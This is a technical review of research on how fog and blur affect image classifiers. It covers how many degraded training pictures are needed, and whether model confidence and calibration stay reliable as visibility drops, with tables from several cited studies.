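The most obvious problem is a lack of examples. If 0.1 percent of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures showed fog, slightly less than the share in BDD100K, there would be 1,280 foggy pictures, or about 1.3 for each of the 1,000 classes. Dividing those among five levels of fog severity leaves an average of about a quarter of a picture per class at each level. The table is based on the assumption that the foggy pictures are a random sample of the training set.

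| Share foggy | Foggy pictures per class | Per class at one severity | Classes with no foggy picture | Classes with none at a given severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.03 | 880 | 975 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 0.26 | 278 | 774 |
| 1% | 13 | 2.6 | 0 | 77 |
| 10% | 128 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The count per class matters only if a network has to learn fog separately for each class. If what it learns from foggy cars also works for foggy dogs, the relevant number is the total, 1,280, rather than the 1.3 per class. Some of the learning surely carries over, since Saikia and colleagues removed many errors by recomputing normalisation statistics from unlabelled pictures. It is unclear how much of the rest carries over.

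Foggy pictures also have little weight in the sum. Training proceeds in small steps, each based on a batch of pictures, and at p = 0.1 percent a batch of 128 contains no foggy picture in 88 percent of the steps. Their relative influence grows, however, as the network learns the clear pictures, because each picture raises the score of its right class in proportion to 1 − q. Late in training, a typical clear picture might have q = 0.999 and a foggy one q = 0.1. Then 999 clear pictures together contribute 999 × 0.001, or about 1, and a single foggy picture contributes 0.9. The small weight should therefore matter mostly early in training, or in a network that never learns to classify the clear pictures well. But a network that concentrates on a few foggy pictures may memorise them, in which case the lack of examples remains a problem.

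A network with few filters may also be unable to handle both kinds of picture well. If a change to the network raises the average loss on clear pictures by a and lowers it on degraded pictures by b, it lowers R only if p·b is greater than (1 − p)·a. At p = 0.1 percent, b has to be more than 999 times as large as a. If accuracy behaved like the loss, training would reject a change that gained 19 points in fog and lost 0.02 points on clear pictures. Such conflicts occur in practice. Yin and colleagues' noise training, for example, raised accuracy slightly on blurred pictures but lowered it by almost ten points in fog. A large network has more room to keep separate filters for each condition.

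Finally, a network can learn to associate fog with particular classes, and when there are very few foggy pictures, these associations can arise by chance. In the 0.1 percent example, about 40 of the 1,000 classes would have four or more foggy pictures, while 278 would have none. A network could learn to favour those 40 classes in foggy pictures, even though their objects are no more common in fog in the real world.

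### Blur shares from 0 to 100 percent

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share of degraded training pictures. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 45,000 pictures from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used another 5,000 to choose the best version of each network.

They applied Gaussian blur (σ = 0.5, 1 or 2 pixels) to a random 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the training pictures and left the rest clear. They trained each network for 100 passes through the data and ran every setting ten times. They then tested each network twice on the 10,000 test pictures, once with all of them clear and once with all of them blurred as strongly as the blurred training pictures. They repeated the experiment with two kinds of noise, including salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels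 black or white.

A blur of σ = 2 is severe in a picture 32 pixels wide, equivalent to σ = 14 in one 224 pixels wide. Networks trained without blurred pictures got about 20 percent of test pictures with this blur right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When 10 to 20 percent of the training pictures were blurred, accuracy rose above 80 percent. For the two milder blurs it reached about 90 percent, close to the 93 percent that this network scores on clear pictures after ordinary training.

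With salt-and-pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels, accuracy rose from about 25 to about 91 percent. The maximum accuracy for strong blur is probably lower, because blur removes fine detail across the whole picture, while this noise leaves four-fifths of the pixels unchanged.

The loss on blurred pictures fell most as the share of degraded training pictures rose from zero to 5 percent, and then levelled off. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues conclude that 10 percent is enough for a large gain in robustness. They report the same pattern in preliminary runs with σ = 4.

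Ten percent of the 45,000 training pictures is 4,500, or 450 per class, and even 5 percent is 225 per class. A share of 0.1 percent would be 45 pictures, or four or five per class. Most of the improvement happens somewhere between zero and 5 percent, but the experiment tested no shares in that range. Accuracy could rise steeply at 0.1 percent or stay flat until 3 percent.

The experiment also did not include fog, and its blurred training pictures had the same kernel as the test pictures. Real blur varies in width, shape and direction, so a training set has to cover many kernels. Pei and colleagues found that training on a 15-pixel motion blur closed only three-tenths of the gap at 40 pixels. The number of pictures that is enough for one known kernel is therefore probably too low for real blur.

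### The cost on clear pictures

Every blurred picture in that experiment replaced a clear one. With the mildest blur, accuracy on clear pictures stayed around 92 percent at every share of blurred pictures, but with the stronger blurs it fell as the share grew.

Chen and Chung (2025), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality*, give exact figures for this loss of accuracy. They trained a small network, with about 325,000 parameters, on 45,000 AI-generated pictures with the same dimensions and number of classes (ten) as CIFAR-10. They blurred between 4 and 100 percent of the training pictures with a Gaussian kernel 5 or 7 pixels wide, and tested the network only on clear pictures.

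| Blurred share of training pictures | Accuracy on clear pictures, 5-pixel kernel | Accuracy on clear pictures, 7-pixel kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 4% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| 12% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 24% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 77.7% | 63.7% |

A share of around 10 percent lowers accuracy by roughly one point. Small differences in this table mean little, though. With the 5-pixel kernel, accuracy drops by about 1.5 points when the share rises from 24 to 25 percent, which must be mostly chance.

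In another test, Chen and Chung replaced half of the training pictures with exact copies of the other half. Accuracy fell to 84.5 percent, almost as low as with half of the pictures blurred. Most of the drop at 50 percent therefore seems to come from having fewer different clear pictures. The blurred pictures did little harm, at least with the narrower kernel. The network also seems to have learned almost nothing about clear pictures from them, although they showed 22,500 scenes that appeared nowhere else in the training data.

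This is weak evidence that clear and blurred pictures compete for capacity, even in such a small network. It also means that adding blurred pictures while keeping all the clear ones should reduce accuracy less than the table suggests.

### RobustCLEVR and shares of 1 percent

An experiment with smaller shares seems to give the opposite result. In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) trained six models on computer-drawn scenes of simple solid objects. They trained each model once on 50,000 clear scenes and once on a set in which each type of corruption affected 1 percent of the scenes, or about 500. More than nine in ten scenes in the second set stayed clear. The corruptions, most of them mild, included several kinds of blur as well as clouds, which are the closest to fog.

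The models do unsupervised object discovery, not classification. They learn without labels to divide a picture into objects, largely by rebuilding the picture from its parts. The score, intersection over union, runs from 0 to 1 and is the area that a discovered region shares with the true object divided by the total area the two cover.

Drenkow and Unberath conclude that the corrupted training scenes generally made the models less robust, except for one called SPACE. The table gives scores first for training on clear scenes only, then for training on the mixed set. The test corruptions had the same range of strengths as those in training.

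| Model | Clear scenes | Gaussian blur | Motion blur | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENESISv2 | 0.225 → 0.194 | 0.218 → 0.191 | 0.137 → 0.147 | 0.201 → 0.185 |
| GNM | 0.550 → 0.543 | 0.466 → 0.456 | 0.226 → 0.221 | 0.243 → 0.231 |
| IODINE | 0.647 → 0.288 | 0.627 → 0.274 | 0.310 → 0.180 | 0.303 → 0.210 |
| SPACE | 0.123 → 0.732 | 0.123 → 0.664 | 0.123 → 0.273 | 0.123 → 0.386 |
| SPAIR | 0.716 → 0.708 | 0.685 → 0.682 | 0.309 → 0.315 | 0.475 → 0.578 |
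| eMORL | 0.411 → 0.197 | 0.397 → 0.192 | 0.226 → 0.130 | 0.318 → 0.170 |

The largest drops are in IODINE and eMORL, but these models also lost more than half of their score on clear scenes, so they became worse overall rather than particularly weak on blur. IODINE's score under clouds was 47 percent of its clear-scene score after clear training and 73 percent after mixed training, so in relative terms it became more robust. This comparison favours the mixed version, though, because a low score has less room to fall. After clear training, SPACE scored 0.123 on everything, including clear scenes, so that run had evidently failed and the huge improvement over it is not informative.

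Results for these models also vary a lot between training runs. In Drenkow and Unberath's earlier experiments, which used a different set of clear training scenes and took the best of three runs, SPACE scored 0.51 on clear scenes and eMORL about 0.2. These differences are about as large as the supposed effect of the corrupted scenes.

GNM and SPAIR are the most informative because their scores on clear scenes hardly changed. GNM became very slightly worse in all four columns. SPAIR stayed level on blur and gained a tenth under clouds, so 500 cloudy scenes in 50,000 may have been enough to help it. When a corruption changed the brightness curve, SPAIR rose from 0.290 to 0.624, while GNM fell from 0.493 to 0.367.

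Drenkow and Unberath note that their result contradicts findings for classifiers. They suggest that a model that learns by reconstructing pictures must also reconstruct the corruption, which doesn't help it find objects. This explanation would not apply to a classifier, because its loss depends only on the label. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a 1 percent share of foggy training pictures would make a classifier worse.

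### The number or the fraction

The CIFAR-10 result could mean that a network needs a certain fraction of blurred pictures or a certain number per class. In ImageNet, 10 percent is 128 pictures per class, while 450 pictures per class is 35 percent. The difference is even greater for web-scale collections, where a tiny fraction can be a very large number of pictures.

The clearest evidence concerns rare classes rather than rare conditions such as fog. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, trained an Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise 1,000 bird species from photographs by birdwatchers. They kept 990 species rare and increased the number of pictures of the other ten. The shares in the table are calculated from their picture counts.

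| Pictures per rare species | Pictures per common species | Share of each rare species | Accuracy on rare species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 34.2% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.009% | 34.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1% | 71.6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 71.0% |

In tests with rare species, accuracy depended much more on the number of training pictures than on their share of the training data. With ten pictures per rare species, reducing the share to an eleventh of its original value did not lower accuracy. With the share held at 0.1 percent, using ten times as many pictures raised accuracy from 33 to 72 percent.

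Van Horn and Perona also showed the rare species more often during training, which raises their weight without adding new pictures, but accuracy on them did not improve. This fits the gradient arithmetic above, in which a rare group's weight matters much less than p suggests.

The share of training pictures showing rare species did affect the answers, however. When 100 common species had 1,000 pictures each and the others had ten, accuracy on the rare species was 38.6 percent. It rose to 50.9 percent when Van Horn and Perona removed the common species from the possible answers. The network could tell the rare birds apart better than its original answers showed, but it was biased towards the common ones. Fog need not cause this problem, because a foggy bus has the same label as a clear one, and "bus" may be a common class. The problem would return if fog were more common in pictures of some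 classes than others.

A rare condition also differs from a rare class because clear pictures of a bus help a network recognise a bus in fog, whereas a network can't name a species it has never seen. In the densest haze that Pei and colleagues tested, networks trained without any hazy pictures still chose the correct class out of 257 for 22 to 33 percent of the objects.

Rolf and colleagues allow for both kinds of learning in a formula for the error on one group:

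error ≈ s²·m^(−a) + u²·N^(−b) + d

In this formula, m is the number of training pictures from the group and N is the total number. The constants s and u measure how much the error depends on m and N, a and b set how quickly the error falls as m and N grow, and d is the error that remains however much data is added. The fraction m/N does not appear in the formula.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a ResNet-18 that classified small CIFAR pictures by whether the subject moves by air or by land. The groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). In the fit, u was practically zero and a was about 0.5, so ten times as many pictures from a group would cut its removable error to about a third, whatever the total number of training pictures. In a set of skin photographs, the total did matter for patients under 55, who benefited from pictures of older patients, but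 not the reverse. They warn that quite different constants can fit the same data. The CIFAR fit also covers only groups with at least 500 pictures, so it can't be extended safely to groups of 45.

The formula has a practical consequence. Suppose that fog makes up a share g of the pictures in use, that the total N is fixed, and that clear and foggy pictures have the same s and a. The average error is then lowest when

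p/(1 − p) = (g/(1 − g))^(1/(1 + a))

With a = 0.5, the best training share of foggy pictures is 4.5 percent if fog appears in 1 percent of the pictures in use, and 1 percent if it appears in 0.1 percent. Even when the only goal is average accuracy over all weather, the training set should therefore contain a larger share of foggy pictures than the system will encounter, because accuracy on any kind of picture improves most with the first few hundred examples. This assumes that foggy and other pictures follow the same curve, and the groups in Rolf and colleagues' data did not always do so.

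For some groups, accuracy hardly depends on their share of the training set. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports tests on three real data sets in which the sensitivity of accuracy to a group's share ranged from zero to 0.14, or about 14 points between a training set with none of the group and one with nothing else. In MIMIC, a medical collection, networks did equally well on an age group whether they had trained only on that group or without it. The paper relates the sensitivity to how easily the groups can be told apart in a network's features. Accuracy on strongly blurred pictures would then be highly sensitive to their share, which is consistent with the 60-point gain on CIFAR-10. Light fog, which reduces accuracy only a little to begin with, should be near the other end of the range.

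### Frequency in web data

The largest study of frequency and accuracy, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), covers web data. It compiled 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and scenes, from 27 test sets and counted how often each appears in five collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. A picture counted only if its caption contained the concept's name and a separate tagging network found the concept in the image. The study then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on four of the collections.

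Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ c + k·log₁₀(f)

f is the number of pictures that show the concept, and c and k are constants for each model and collection. Each tenfold increase in f adds the same k points. If one step up takes 900 additional pictures, the next takes 9,000 and the one after that 90,000.

A concept with many pictures in the collection is also more likely to have some that closely resemble the test pictures, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues analysed a model trained on 150 million pictures from LAION, after the 50 million most similar to the test pictures had been removed. Accuracy dropped, but the logarithmic relationship remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic pictures with a different mix of concepts.

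On a test built from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, all 40 CLIP models did worse than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap tended to be smaller for larger models.

If the same rule held for fog, raising the share of foggy pictures from 0.01 to 0.1 percent would help as much as raising it from 1 to 10 percent, so each added picture would help most when there are few. But the study did not count degraded pictures, and fog differs from a concept like "worm snake". CLIP needs pictures captioned "worm snake" to learn that name, whereas to recognise a bus in fog it needs foggy pictures with "bus" in the caption, even if the caption doesn't mention fog. Counts based on captions would probably miss most blurred pictures, since few people mention blur when they describe a photograph.

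The logarithmic rule also can't hold indefinitely. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on blurred pictures levelled off once about 10 percent of the training pictures were blurred, because it was close to the highest the network could reach. The rule may describe the rise before that point, but the experiment included no measurements there.

The comparison is also between different concepts, and rare ones may be harder to recognise. A worm snake, for example, is difficult to tell from other small brown snakes however many pictures there are. Removing similar pictures does not correct for this. The result also doesn't help to decide whether accuracy depends on the number of training pictures or the fraction. Within one collection, the fraction is the number divided by a constant, so a graph of accuracy against either has the same shape.

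### Separating the two

The evidence from birds and from animals and vehicles, together with the arithmetic on gradients, suggests that accuracy depends more on the number of degraded pictures than on their share. If a large network trains long enough to fit its training pictures, a few thousand foggy pictures should help about as much among a million clear ones as among a hundred thousand. The share probably matters more for small networks and short training. These conclusions are inferred from results for classes and groups, not for conditions such as fog. The smallest share of any degradation in these experiments is Drenkow and Unberath's 1 percent, and all the degradations are artificial.

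A direct test would vary the number and the fraction separately, for example with three training sets:

| Training set | Total pictures | Foggy pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,280,000 | 1,280 | 0.1% |
| B | 128,000 | 1,280 | 1% |
| C | 1,280,000 | 12,800 | 1% |

B has the same number of foggy pictures as A and the same fraction as C. Its network would be worse overall, because it has fewer pictures to learn from, so raw accuracy in fog would not be a fair comparison. A better measure is the part of the avoidable loss that the foggy pictures recover:

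recovered = (accuracy with share p − accuracy with p = 0) / (accuracy with matched training − accuracy with p = 0)

All three accuracies are for foggy test pictures and training sets of the same total size. Accuracy depends on the number of degraded training pictures if B recovers about as much as A, and on their fraction if B recovers about as much as C. Every run should use the same number of training steps, since a smaller set otherwise means shorter training.

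A fourth set could repeat each of A's foggy pictures ten times, which would raise their share without adding new ones. A fifth could put all of A's foggy pictures into half of the classes. Accuracy in fog on the other half would show whether a network has to learn fog separately for each class, and so whether the number that matters is the 1.3 foggy pictures per class or the 1,280 in total.

With synthetic fog, these tests would need little more than computing time. For real fog, Foggy Driving, Foggy Zurich, ACDC and RTTS together have only a few thousand labelled pictures. That is enough for A and B but not for C, and the pictures show streets instead of ImageNet's thousand classes.

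## Does confidence fall when accuracy falls?

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with low confidence, because the user can discard it or take another picture. Two early studies seem to disagree about whether wrong answers on degraded pictures come with low confidence. A 2016 study found that confidence drops on blurred pictures, while a 2019 study found that confidence becomes less reliable as pictures differ more from the training data.

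In the first, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, applied defocus blur to the ImageNet validation pictures and gave them to a VGG-16 trained on clear ones. They measured how widely the network spread its probabilities over the 1,000 classes, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

The entropy H is zero if one class gets all the probability, and ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 if all 1000 classes get equal probability. Its exponential, exp(H), is the number of equally likely classes that would give the same entropy.

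| Blur radius (shorter side of picture 384 pixels) | Right class among the five most likely | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1.18 | 3 | 1.21 |
| 4 pixels | 81.5% | 2.61 | 14 | 2.65 |
| 8 pixels | 61.0% | 3.80 | 45 | 3.87 |

The network's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that a system could use this drop in confidence as a signal to request another photograph.

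The last column allows a stricter check. Cross-entropy normally means the average of the usual training loss, −ln q. If classes with a probability of 0.3 turn out to be right 30 percent of the time, and so on for every other probability, the average cross-entropy equals the average entropy. Here they differ by less than 2 percent at every level of blur. If the column has its usual meaning, VGG-16 lowered its confidence by about the right amount, at least on average. (Overconfidence on some pictures and underconfidence on others could still cancel out.)

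*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) cites *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) as one of several studies in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift from the training data grew. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), the 2019 study also found that a standard correction for overconfidence often fails under even a moderate shift.

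Researchers have had a similar dispute about calibration in general. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that they found the networks of 2017 poorly calibrated and later argued that those of 2021 were well calibrated, but that architectures, training methods and even the test sets had changed in between. Results for VGG-16 therefore may not hold for current classifiers.

### Calibration and ranking

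The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts a network's answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |acc_b − conf_b|, summed over all bins b

n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, acc_b is the bin's accuracy and conf_b its average confidence. Suppose that a classifier gives 100 answers on foggy pictures, which fall into two bins.

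| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 (80%) | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.75 | 20 (40%) | 0.35 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.25. It is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The average confidence minus the overall accuracy is 0.85 − 0.60 = +0.25, and the positive sign means the classifier is overconfident.

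A second measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

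In the example there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. If all answers in a bin have the same confidence, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs and ties in 1,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 500)/2,400 = 0.71.

A classifier can have a perfect AUROC and a poor ECE, or the reverse. Suppose that half of a classifier's answers are right, and that it gives 0.99 confidence to every right answer and 0.91 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 0.95 and its ECE is 0.45. A user who knew this could avoid every error by discarding answers below 0.95, but one who took the confidence at face value would expect 5% of answers to be wrong instead of 50%. A classifier that guesses among four options and always gives a confidence of 0.25 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

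### Calibration by severity

Hekler and colleagues tested three older ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on 19 corruptions at the five ImageNet-C severities. As severity increased, ECE rose for the older classifiers, as in the earlier studies, but fell for the newer ones.

The newer classifiers' expected calibration error (ECE) fell on degraded pictures because they were underconfident on clear ones. On clear pictures, ConvNeXt has an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an ECE of 0.094, which puts its average confidence near 77 percent. If its accuracy and confidence both fell to 65 percent on degraded pictures, its ECE could drop almost to zero, even though accuracy had fallen by 21 points and confidence by only 12. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in all six classifiers as the pictures got worse, though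 ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe corruption.

This safety margin may not hold for other tasks. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error increased with classification error in all of them, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suspect that the good results on ImageNet come from extensive pretraining on similar pictures. Their figures are also averages over all 19 corruptions, so they don't show how confidence changes in fog or blur alone.

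Lehmann and colleagues give separate results for motion blur and cloud, but only in satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple final layer on top of each of 16 networks and tested them on four classification datasets. Their synthetic cloud covers about a fifth of the image at severity 1 and all of it at severity 5. Cloud seen from above hides the ground in a similar way to fog, though the two are different.

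| Condition | Average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | about 0.04 on average |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% | below 0.2 for 13 of the 16 networks |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | above 0.2 for 15 of the 16 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | from 0.32 to 0.82 |

Nearly all the networks became overconfident, and more so at each higher severity level. The networks that were best calibrated on clear pictures were not the best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and found a value of 0.07 at severity 3. This value is imprecise because there were only 16 networks, but the rankings agreed less as severity increased under every corruption they tried. Good calibration on clear pictures therefore gives little assurance of good calibration on degraded ones.

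Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether a network could avoid errors by declining to classify the 10% of pictures on which it was least confident. The gain in accuracy shrank to about zero as the cloud thickened, and they conclude that networks can't avoid confident errors in this way.

However, that result is partly arithmetic. At 84 percent accuracy, removing a tenth of the answers, all of them wrong, would raise accuracy to 93 percent. At 15 percent accuracy, doing the same would raise it only to 17 percent, because most of the remaining answers would still be wrong. The gains under thick cloud therefore had to be small, however well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

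Their other measure of ranking, the eAURC, is fairer. It is zero if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, it is about −a·ln a, where a is the accuracy.

| Condition | Measured eAURC | Value if confidence were useless |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

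The last column is approximate because it uses accuracy averaged over networks and data sets. But it suggests that confidence still gave some information about errors at severity 3 and little at severity 5.

The same tendency appears in segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tests networks that outline camouflaged objects under eight corruptions, including fog, motion blur and Gaussian blur.

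| Segmentation network | ECE, clear | ECE, average over all corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| ZoomNet | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| PFNet | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.029 | 0.035 |

The errors are much smaller than those for satellite pictures, probably because camouflaged objects are usually small and most of the background is easy. RobustCODLite, Sayem's own network, has the smallest increase, but it was trained on the same eight corruptions and has an extra output that predicts its own mistakes. There are no separate ECE figures for fog and blur, but fog lowered segmentation quality only slightly and motion blur lowered it a lot, so blur probably accounts for more of the increase.

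### Confidence at a known visibility

Fauzan and Surya recorded how confident their five vision-language models were at each visibility when answering the same four-option question about the object in the red box. The table shows average confidence, with the accuracy of one model for comparison.

| Visibility | Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-2B | Gemma-4-E2B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
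|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Blank grey picture | 26% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

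In the thickest fog, all five models perform at chance, yet four of them have an average confidence between 0.68 and 0.84. Qwen3-VL-2B has an ECE of 0.56 there, almost the largest possible for a model that picks among four options at random with a confidence of 0.81.

SmolVLM2 is the exception, because its confidence falls with its accuracy. It is underconfident down to 15.6 m, where its confidence is 0.49 and its accuracy is 54 percent. At 1.95 m it is overconfident, though much less than the others, with a confidence of 0.38 and an accuracy of 25 percent. Fauzan and Surya describe it as underconfident throughout, but their own figures at 1.95 m contradict this.

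The ranking of answers holds up longer than the calibration. The AUROC of confidence as a detector of errors was:

| Visibility | Qwen3-VL-2B | InternVL3.5-2B | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 m | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 15.6 m | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 1.95 m | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

At 15.6 m visibility, Qwen3-VL-2B is overconfident by 17 points on average but still gives a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 89 percent of the time. An engineer with some labelled foggy pictures could choose a sensible confidence cut-off at that visibility. At 1.95 m no cut-off would help, because the few correct answers are lucky guesses and nothing in the picture distinguishes them from the wrong ones.

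A confidence cut-off chosen on clear pictures would fail well before that. Fauzan and Surya pooled all answers at visibilities of 15.6 m or less, including those from a parallel test that simulated clear water instead of fog. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, 45 percent were correct for Qwen3-VL-2B, 50 percent for InternVL3.5 and 46 percent for Gemma-4. These high-confidence answers made up half of Qwen3-VL-2B's total.

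They also asked the models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This was even less informative for the smaller models. From clear pictures to the thickest fog, the average fell from 95 to 90 for Qwen3-VL-2B, rose from 90 to 93 for InternVL3.5, and stayed at 100 for Gemma-4. Only the larger Qwen3-VL-4B showed a marked drop, from 95 to 61, and SmolVLM2 produced no usable number. In a follow-up on 300 pictures, Fauzan and Surya added an instruction to give a low number if the image was too unclear. At 1.95 m, Qwen3-VL-2B then averaged 96, higher than without the instruction.

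These models may also be well calibrated on clear pictures partly because the question is easy. A model whose confidence is always near 1 looks well calibrated wherever it is nearly always right. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested a compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on open questions about ordinary photographs. The model answered 55.6 percent correctly, with a nearly constant confidence of about 0.999. Erol computed confidence from the probabilities of all the words in the answer, which partly measures fluency, so the figure is not directly comparable, but it still shows severe overconfidence without any fog.

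### The blank grey picture

Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence is 0.81 in the thickest fog and 0.82 on a plain grey picture. The other four models' confidence also differs by no more than 0.01 between the two. This suggests that in dense fog their confidence comes almost entirely from the question and the answer options. Without visual information, a model still scores some options higher than others, perhaps because of their wording or position in the list, and the softmax turns that difference into a high probability. Similar averages don't prove that a model chooses the same option in both cases. Comparing its answers question by question would test that.

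The blank-picture value also affects how to interpret Fauzan and Surya's main result, that confidence lags behind accuracy by a factor of at least 6.2 in visibility. They looked for the visibility at which confidence falls halfway from its value in clear conditions to 0.25. The four confident models never get that low, so the factor is a lower limit set by the thickest fog tested. However, their confidence has nearly reached its blank-picture value by 7.8 m, so thicker fog could hardly reduce it further.

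If the scale ends at the blank-picture value instead of 0.25, the half-way points for confidence, calculated from the published averages, lie between about 14 and 17 m, compared with 12 to 14 m for accuracy. So confidence begins to fall at about the right visibility, or even slightly early, but stops falling far too soon. That fits the high AUROC at 15.6 m, where confidence still responds to the picture. Thicker fog won't produce a warning, because confidence has by then stopped falling.

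### Why softmax confidence can stay high

The softmax gives equal probabilities only if all the scores are equal, and nothing in an ordinary network makes them equal when the object disappears.

A toy calculation shows what can happen between a clear picture and pure fog. Suppose that a clear picture of a bus gets scores of 6 for bus, 1 for bench, 1 for boat and 0 for bird, and that pure fog gets 3 for boat and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that the scores in partial fog are a weighted average of the two, with weight t on the clear picture and 1 − t on the fog. The scores of real networks don't mix in such straight proportion.

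| Share t from the clear picture | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bus | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | bus | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | bus | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | boat | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | boat | 0.81 |
| 0 | boat | 0.87 |

Confidence falls while the two sets of scores are close, then rises again as the fog's scores become larger. A test that stopped at t = 0.4 would find that low confidence gives fair warning of errors, but it would not reach the high-confidence errors that occur closer to t = 0. This may be one reason early tests with moderate blur gave reassuring results.

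Confidence dips in the same way, but less, in Fauzan and Surya's second task, which uses yes-or-no questions. InternVL3.5's average confidence falls from 0.98 in clear pictures to 0.89 at 7.8 m, then rises to 0.92 in thicker fog. SmolVLM2's falls from 0.77 to 0.72 at 31.3 m, then rises to 0.79 in the thickest fog. By that point, both models' accuracy has dropped to 50 percent because they answer "no" to most questions.

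Training does little to prevent confident errors on degraded pictures if the training set contains few of these pictures. A confident wrong answer raises the training loss sharply, so a network learns to lower its confidence on the kinds of training pictures it often gets wrong. If the training set has no foggy pictures, confident errors in fog never raise the loss.

Lehmann and colleagues found signs that confidence can also stay high because the network's internal features barely change when pictures are degraded. In that case, the final layer receives nothing that would lower its confidence. The researchers compared the features of clear and degraded pictures using a similarity score that is 1 when the pictures keep the same arrangement relative to one another. The score was about 0.82 for networks pretrained on satellite pictures and about 0.61 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.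 The satellite networks lost just as much accuracy, but they gave confident wrong answers on strongly shifted pictures more than twice as often (14 percent of test pictures against 6).

This explanation is plausible but far from established. One satellite network, Panopticon, had similarly stable features and was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, and the second group's training often included artificially blurred pictures, which may have helped its calibration. Lehmann and colleagues say that only comparing networks that differ solely in their pretraining data could settle the question.

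### Calibration fitted on clear pictures

The most common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides every score by the same number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(s_k/T) / Σ exp(s_j/T)

Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on a set of labelled pictures kept out of training. For scores of 4, 2 and 1, the confidence is 0.98 at T = 0.5, 0.84 at T = 1 and 0.63 at T = 2. Changing T does not change which score is highest, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same.

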